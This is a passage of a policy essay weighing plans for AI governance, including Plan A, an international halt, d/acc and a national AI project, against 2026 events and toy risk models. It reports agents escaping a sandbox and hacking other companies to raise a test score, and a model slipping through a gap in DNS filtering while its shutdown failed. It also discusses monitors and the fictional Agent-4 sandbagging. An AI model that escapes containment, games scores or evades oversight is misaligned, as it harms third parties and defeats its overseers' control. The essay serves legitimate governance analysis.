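Like MAGIC's limit, that protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a fall of two-thirds a year in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, after ten years the same 16 chips could take 35 minutes to train a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴ operations. They therefore want governments to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They call the ban regrettable and say it should be as narrow as possible,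 allowing work on things like self-driving cars. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Enforcement begins with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the others could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the attempt by other means. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against weapons programmes. They think an American pause without China would gain only about six months. If both countries paused but there was no enforcement elsewhere, they think it would gain perhaps a couple of years.

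| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **New models** | Better ones each year under a shared ceiling, then a pause at expert level | None above 10²⁴ operations |
| **Research on training methods** | Published; governments ban the most dangerous kinds | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| **Disputes** | Governments bargain case by case | Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
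| **Ending** | AIs take over the gravest decisions, perhaps in 2040 | Governments lift the halt when they judge it safe, perhaps after decades |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government would have the power to concentrate chips in known places, monitor training and keep track of researchers, and it could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards. They consider the present course worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight.

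The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it isn't, people would live under these powers for decades to prevent something that was not about to happen. The agreement also relies on Washington and Beijing to use their enforcement powers only for their stated purpose. But an abusive inspector is easier to remove than an abusive ruler with a superintelligence, so misplaced trust is easier to correct under the halt.

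Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can do much of the work of improving AI, and delay weakens their proposal. Enforcement after that point would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point is closer now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

The AI Futures Project takes a halt seriously but expects even a well-run one to collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, worries about Plan A. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press on, though he can imagine the attempt frightening governments into a halt. One commenter suggested destroying the chip factories too, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to start. Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that this might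 be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, would matter a great deal in one that had destroyed them.

### Those who would rather not choose a leader

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone will win a race to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a company with a much better model would still need hospitals, banks and armies to adopt it, and would not suddenly gain power over them.

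They also think that keeping AI in a few hands would make society fragile. If many services depend on the same model, one flaw can affect them all, and outsiders are less able to find it if they can't study the model. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If every service uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all fail. With four independent models, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 19%, but the chance that all four fail is less than one in 100,000. Diffusion therefore makes small failures more common and total failure very rare, which is better overall if society can survive the small ones.

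Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They would put more effort into email filters and other defences at the point of attack, because a model asked to write an email often can't tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. These defences don't depend on any company or government having good judgement.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make these arguments irrelevant. The dispute depends partly on where AI gets used first. Hospitals may take decades to adopt it, but an AI company can use its own model for research the day the model finishes training. Kokotajlo complains that the companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's.

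In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined several AI 2027 authors in a statement of common ground. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The argument about adoption has continued in 2026. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who installs AI systems for a living, reported that better models had so far increased the demand for people to deploy them, because greater intelligence alone doesn't solve the problems of liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge. This is good evidence about ordinary businesses, but we can infer little from it about AI laboratories.

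Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports a similar policy for different reasons. Since 2023 he has promoted "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as software mathematically proven free of certain faults, secure open hardware, and better defences against pandemics. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objected that the leading AI in that scenario gains tremendous powers of attack while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if defences can keep up, the world doesn't need a benevolent leader to develop advanced AI first, and that withholding good AI from everyone else makes them easier to conquer. He expects advanced AI to take longer to arrive than AI 2027 does, and says his arguments become stronger the longer it takes.

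Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may do serious harm for a few years first. This is the weakest point of Buterin's approach, because a single successful attack could kill millions of people before defences improve again.

By July 2026, Buterin was less sure how AI would develop. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that he would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident that AI was normal technology. If he were confident of superintelligence by 2030, he would be closer to Plan A's position: "it's naive, but every other option is naive squared". He still promotes defensive technology because it is worth having in either case, and is still uncomfortable with companies and intellectuals who want their own side to dominate.

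He also thinks some ways of stopping AI are much safer than others. In January 2025 he suggested chips that would need weekly permission from three international bodies, designed so that nobody could switch off one owner's chips without switching off everyone's. He likes compute destruction in Plan A for the same reason. It would let any of a few countries halt AI worldwide, but no country could disarm the others while exempting itself.

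Buterin proposes a compromise: agree in advance on what would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an extraordinary pandemic. Sceptics could sign because they don't expect these things to happen, and people worried about AI could sign because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since developers have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. The triggers also might not come in time, because a misaligned AI that was waiting for the right time to act would have no reason to cause mass unemployment first.

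## What the record shows about companies and governments

When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, nobody knew from experience how a company or a government would behave with dangerous AI. Events in 2026 provided some evidence. OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents and paused training twice. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow down. The Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to military use of its AI. The US government has never built a leading model itself, so the closest precedent for a government AI project is still the Manhattan Project.

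### Keeping AI secure and contained

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

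The company was running these models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The motive fits the premise of *AI 2027* that an AI comes to want whatever scores well in training, but these agents don't seem to have had any larger plan.

OpenAI then rebuilt its defences. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step. If the detectors found a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.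 OpenAI accepted these burdens although no law required it to. Aschenbrenner had doubted that a company would do so while its rivals avoided them.

The new defences failed within five weeks. On 20 September, a model was practising searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring triggered an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

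The incident is worrying even though sending questions to a chatbot does little harm. This was an ordinary search exercise, and OpenAI had a written safety case for it. In the safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The monitoring worked, but it was of little use because OpenAI had no working way to stop the model. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of someone ordering a halt.

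All this supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of company security, but only indirectly, because he feared spies getting in and these cases involved AIs getting out. A network with an overlooked way out may well have overlooked ways in too, though nobody has shown that spies used one at OpenAI. Scores for how well 16 companies kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House from 2023 on are more direct evidence. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists an average of 17% for protecting model weights, the lowest figure for any promise in its table. Eleven companies scored zero, and Anthropic did best with 75%. The scores depend on what companies made public, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, so some of the zeros may be due more to secrecy than to weak security.

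The government's own record of keeping secrets is not reassuring. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project's sites, censored mail and kept most workers from learning more than their own jobs required. Klaus Fuchs nevertheless gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, approached Soviet intelligence when he was about 19. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, worked at Oak Ridge with an Army clearance, and most Americans first heard of him in 2007. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, in August 1949, though the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date.

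Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Secrecy as good as the Manhattan Project's would therefore protect an AI less well than it protected the bomb. This weakens the assumption that putting the government in command would keep the weights safe, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's narrower claim that the government would do better than a start-up. The comparison is also imperfect, because the government of the 1940s was sharing its work with a British mission and fighting on the same side as the Soviet Union.

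One company's accidents also don't show how careful the others are. OpenAI may have had more accidents than other companies, or it may have looked harder for them and disclosed more. It published a report on the September escape within five days, whereas the public in *AI 2027* learns about Agent-4 only from a leak. But outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI's account is complete. Kahn reports that the research group Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

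### Slowing down

OpenAI held itself back several times in the summer and autumn of 2026:

- By 20 July it had suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.
- In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, following the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.
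- After the September escape it stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.
- On 28 September, during that pause, it also halted the release of a new model because of safety concerns.

This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that commercial pressure would settle such questions. OpenAI had close rivals and wrote that the changes had brought great cost and delays to its research. The committee in the first ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, votes to carry on.

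However, the pauses were short. The two halts in training total 25 days, just over a quarter of the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example. The evidence was also unusually clear, because other companies had noticed somebody breaking into their computers. Both documents are mainly about a harder case, in which the warning signs are ambiguous and the company could lose its lead by waiting. The first pause on the list is closer to that case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company saw when staff used the model, and nothing suggests that outsiders were pressing the company to act on them.

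OpenAI's written rules were less decisive than its reaction to an emergency. Its policy for dangerous models promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until the company had specified suitable safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts suspected the models behind the July attack had already reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached it. The company continued some of Astra's training and testing on systems that met its new standards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and described the safeguards the company was preparing for release.

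This may have been within the rules, because the promise allows development to continue once the safeguards exist. But the company had written the rule, decided when it applied and judged its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets its leaders, supervised by a board committee, reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. After the September escape, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an aspiration for now. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted an independent board to accept or reject such documents, but so far OpenAI has mostly assessed its own.

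Many people inside the companies doubt that any one company can slow down for long on its own. On 28 July, employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei. The signatories feared that AI doing AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They wanted the US government to help build tools, as part of an international effort, for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

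A chief executive who signs such a statement concedes much of Aschenbrenner's point about competition, but he is asking for someone to enforce rules among competing companies, whereas Aschenbrenner proposed merging them. The statement fits better with Hadshar and Davidson's view that several companies could be safe enough if the government regulated the race between them. OpenAI has since asked governments to change companies' incentives and help them coordinate, and has promised detailed proposals on pacing.

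Two months after the statement, President Trump and leaders from six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

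In December the companies agreed to have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. The promises are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. These steps are useful, but none of them provides a way to slow several companies down at once, which the employees had asked for.

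The United States and China had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do much with China, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" The fictional President in the first ending of *AI 2027* rejects a treaty for almost the same reason. Aschenbrenner's plan requires Washington to use a lead for safety work, and Trump's remark supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that it would. But the remark is weak evidence of what Trump would do in a crisis, and by November he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi.

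The Manhattan Project continued without slowing down after its original purpose disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed, and they worked faster than ever after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so momentum alone doesn't explain the decision. Still, it suggests that a government that starts a national project to win a race may find a new reason to finish it once the race is over.

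### What outsiders can see

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private both companies sought a good deal of control over publication. They worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. That fear is reasonable, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that the facts a company wants to protect can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

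The first agreements differ considerably. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. It pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted report to a safety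 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says this is not employee-level access, which Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but thinks people should also be glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

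The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses a similar distinction to keep its best models from British testers. OpenAI's evaluators and the board committee would see more than those testers did, but these agreements still fall far short of the outside access that Kokotajlo wanted.

Outsiders can also learn what is happening from employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking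 to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts don't show who is right. This could be an early example of the removal of possible whistleblowers that *AI 2027* describes, or an ordinary dispute about confidentiality. Either way, OpenAI decided for itself whether its researchers had said too much to an outside evaluator. The protected channels for dissent that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have given employees a clearer rule beforehand.

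A government project could reveal even less. In 1943, a Senate committee investigating war spending asked about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became President in April 1945. In 1944, officials told seven leaders of the House and Senate about the atomic bomb because they needed help getting the money through Congress without questions. Most other members voted for a project costing about $2 billion without knowing it existed.

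Aschenbrenner counts partly on his Project's need for money to bring in Congress. But private companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so a modern president might not need to tell even seven people. Congress already has to ask what the policy is. In August 2026, senators gave the administration 30 days to explain its current approach to AI model access and called for a public framework set out in law (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). This is still far more open than in 1943, since the senators at least knew what to ask about.

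In this comparison, the companies do somewhat better than Kokotajlo feared. OpenAI has published reports on its own failures and, as Mowshowitz notes, data on how its models have improved over time. But it could stop publishing this information at any time, and the Manhattan Project became so secret only after the government decided that the bomb was urgent.

### Who can overrule a company

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. No one has held clearer legal power over the head of a leading AI company. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors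 who had voted to dismiss him soon left the board.

Aschenbrenner's conclusion that such structures collapse under pressure seems fair for this case. But the directors explained themselves badly, and some of the staff stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk. A board that had better reasons and explained them clearly might have won. The crisis also complicates the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader's need for human staff is a check on him, because here the staff protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him. If AI had been doing most of the work, the staff's threat to quit would have mattered less, and the result would have depended on whether the AI obeyed the board or Altman.

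OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. State officials therefore overruled a leading AI company on an important question, a possibility the documents hardly consider. Nobody has yet tested whether the new board could remove a popular chief executive.

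State legislatures have also acted. California's law led OpenAI to write its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company also uses to comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks of AI evading oversight, models it uses internally. The newsletter Transformer describes three proposals in Congress that would go further.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main contents |
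|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
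| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed in Congress | A federal regulator, official evaluations, power to block dangerous models |

The state laws mostly require companies to write things down and report them. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and its largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company could afford the fine, though it might not like the publicity. The laws also depend heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 companies' safety frameworks because legislators increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, yet it was unclear what each one committed its company to do.

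The federal proposals would let someone outside an AI company block its plans. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about twice the length of the whole crisis in *AI 2027*. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

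The record so far supports the claim in *AI 2027* that company leaders make most of the important decisions themselves. It gives less support to Aschenbrenner's belief that a government takeover is the only real alternative, since state officials have already forced one company to change its plans without running the company.

### Who can overrule the government

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best recent test of Aschenbrenner's confidence in American institutions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and that talks failed.

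In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth's department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

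Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one of the labels and the President's order. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the government had probably punished the company for disagreeing with it. The department had also skipped steps that Congress required, including considering less intrusive measures. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the label was unlawful.

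Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for Pentagon work. In the majority's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

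Aschenbrenner can point to the speed of the first ruling, which stopped a presidential order within about a month even though the administration said national security was at stake. But by the autumn the company had won one case and lost the other, and most of the military restrictions remained. The courts restrained the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but they did not decide how the military may use AI. As A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* notes, the March order left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

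Many people will reasonably think that an elected government should not need a company's permission to use a weapon or a computer program. The appeals court's worry resembles the one about secret loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But the paper also warns about AI that checks only whether an order is legal, and the department's demand for all lawful uses illustrates that danger.

The case gives mixed evidence on whether several companies can restrain a president better than one. Anthropic refused and stayed in business. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to hold similar limits, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. If either company accepts the government's terms, Anthropic's refusal will mainly have moved the contract to a competitor.

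In a merged national project, no separate company could have refused or sued. The Manhattan Project's scientists could only try to persuade. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. They sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, was slow to pass it on, and Truman apparently never saw it.

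## How each verdict changes when the leader is changed

Neither companies nor governments have a record good enough to settle who should lead. Anyone who recommends concentration or diffusion should therefore check whether the advice would still make sense if the leader were worse or better than they expect. A small model with invented numbers is a good place to start.

### When one leader is safer than many

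Let *m* be the chance that people lose control of the AI. Let *a* be the chance that, if they keep control, someone uses it to seize power or do something comparably bad. The total risk is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. A more competent leader has a lower *m*, and a more accountable one usually has a lower *a*.

Suppose a single leader has time to test its models carefully, so its *m* is 0.15, but faces few checks, so its *a* is 0.10. The total risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 0.235. Many builders racing one another might have a higher *m* of 0.25 but an *a* of only 0.05, because they could resist a would-be dictator among them. Their total risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.2875, so concentration is safer in this example by about five percentage points.

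A different leader can reverse this verdict. If the leader's *m* stays at 0.15, concentration is safer only if the leader's *a* is below about 0.16. If the leader is no more careful than the many builders, with an *m* of 0.25, its *a* has to be below 0.05. A monopoly would then have to be harder to abuse than a crowd of competitors, which is a hard condition to meet.

So far the two disasters count equally. Someone who thinks one is worse can multiply the second term, (1 − *m*)*a*, by a weight:

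| Abuse compared with losing control | One leader | Many builders | Concentration is safer if the leader's *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.193 | 0.269 | 0.28 |
| Equally bad | 0.235 | 0.288 | 0.16 |
| Twice as bad | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.10 |
| Three times as bad | 0.405 | 0.363 | 0.08 |

With these figures, having many builders becomes the better choice once abuse is a little over twice as bad as losing control. That weighting would be strange for someone who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone, but less so for someone who expects the AI to spare most people and a dictatorship to last forever.

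### What a race does to caution

The invented figures assume that many builders are more likely than one to lose control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines why that might be so. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

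A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's working AI would be as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters most, and when µ is low, a team can win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a state in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In that state, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). All the teams choose that level of safety, or total safety if the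 figure is above 1, so more teams or more enmity means less safety.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
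| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every column, and ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But five teams can be safer than two when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two.

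When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety is Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. At that level of safety, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead allows more safety fits this formula well. But the formula also implies that halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead, and he says much less about reducing enmity.

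However, this leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, which the committee in the first ending of AI 2027 fails to do. The teams also know exactly how safe they are. A team with no rivals would choose total safety and never cause a disaster, but a real project with no rivals could still misjudge its AI.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out what the winner does with its power. Enmity measures how much a team would mind a rival's victory, but the danger they calculate includes only AI disasters. A winner who builds a perfectly controllable AI and uses it to become a dictator counts as a success. They suggest encouraging groups to merge, which is good advice for lowering *m*, but a merger could raise *a* by more.

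People who fear only misalignment also have a reason to care about accountability, because it can lower enmity. The summary of AI 2027 predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". A country that expects to surrender to a winner nobody can restrain has an enmity close to 1. If it owned part of the winning project, or trusted somebody to restrain it, its enmity would be lower and both sides could be more cautious. Shared ownership might therefore reduce *m* as well as *a*.

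The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capability when they can't make agreements, so it is a weaker argument against openness at AI companies than it may seem. Secrecy can also interfere with trust, as the paper acknowledges, and teams need some trust before they can agree to stop racing.

### Exchanging the leaders

Situational Awareness gives four main reasons for the Project: security, a sane chain of command, safety, and stability abroad. Suppose the Project goes ahead, but the Oversight Committee from AI 2027 runs it. The security argument still holds, because in the story American data centres are secure enough by December 2027 to hold China to a stalemate in cyberwarfare. But some of the people at the top of the chain of command are now executives whom voters can't remove.

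The case for safety does worse. Some of the evidence against Agent-4 is that copies of the model get better at some alignment tasks when noise disrupts their workings, as if the undisturbed model had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Aschenbrenner worries about ambiguous measurements like this one, and six of the ten committee members vote to carry on. Two months earlier, officials and the company had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for suspicious data centres, but it doesn't help if the people in charge don't want to use it. If the committee's *m* is 0.25 and its *a* is 0.20, the Project's total risk is 0.40, well above the 0.2875 for many builders.

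If Congress and the courts could overrule the committee in AI 2027, a seizure of power would be less likely. But about ten alignment researchers would still be trying to understand an AI more capable than they are, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The story would still be a warning about concentration of power, though a weaker one.

The leader also changes in the AI Futures Project's variant with three closely matched American companies. In the original slowdown ending, the President merges the other projects into OpenBrain. In the variant, he chooses between OpenBrain and Elaris, and picks Elaris because its model looks more trustworthy in tests. Elaris then uses 20% of its computing power for alignment and control. Both mergers concentrate AI, but the one in the variant puts a more careful company in charge. The President has this choice only because Elaris had kept up with OpenBrain,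 so a period of diffusion may be useful even to someone who wants concentration in the end.

MacAskill's project modelled on Intelsat depends on the United States keeping its promises, or on its allies being able to stop it from breaking them. If an American president ignored treaties and courts, the allies' votes would no longer matter, and the divided key couldn't stop a copy of the AI already running in an American data centre. The allies would still have any kill switches they had installed, and their chips and chipmaking machines would give them leverage until American factories could replace them.

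If *a* is 0.20 when nothing restrains the United States and 0.05 when the safeguards work, a project with an *m* of 0.15 is safer than many builders as long as the safeguards work a little over a quarter of the time. That may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because a president who wanted to take over would try to disable the safeguards first. And if Washington refused foreign kill switches from the start, as MacAskill thinks it might, the design would offer little more protection than Aschenbrenner's Project with foreign investors.

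Finally, if a company had security as good as the government's, Situational Awareness would lose one of its strongest arguments for the Project. Aschenbrenner also complains that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed because the companies have so few internal controls, but this company would presumably have fixed that. Its chief executive would still command a superintelligence, though, and competitors could still push the company to race. It would also have no authority to stop North Korea or a terrorist group from building a superintelligence. The government would still need power over the company, but would have much less reason to merge it with its rivals.

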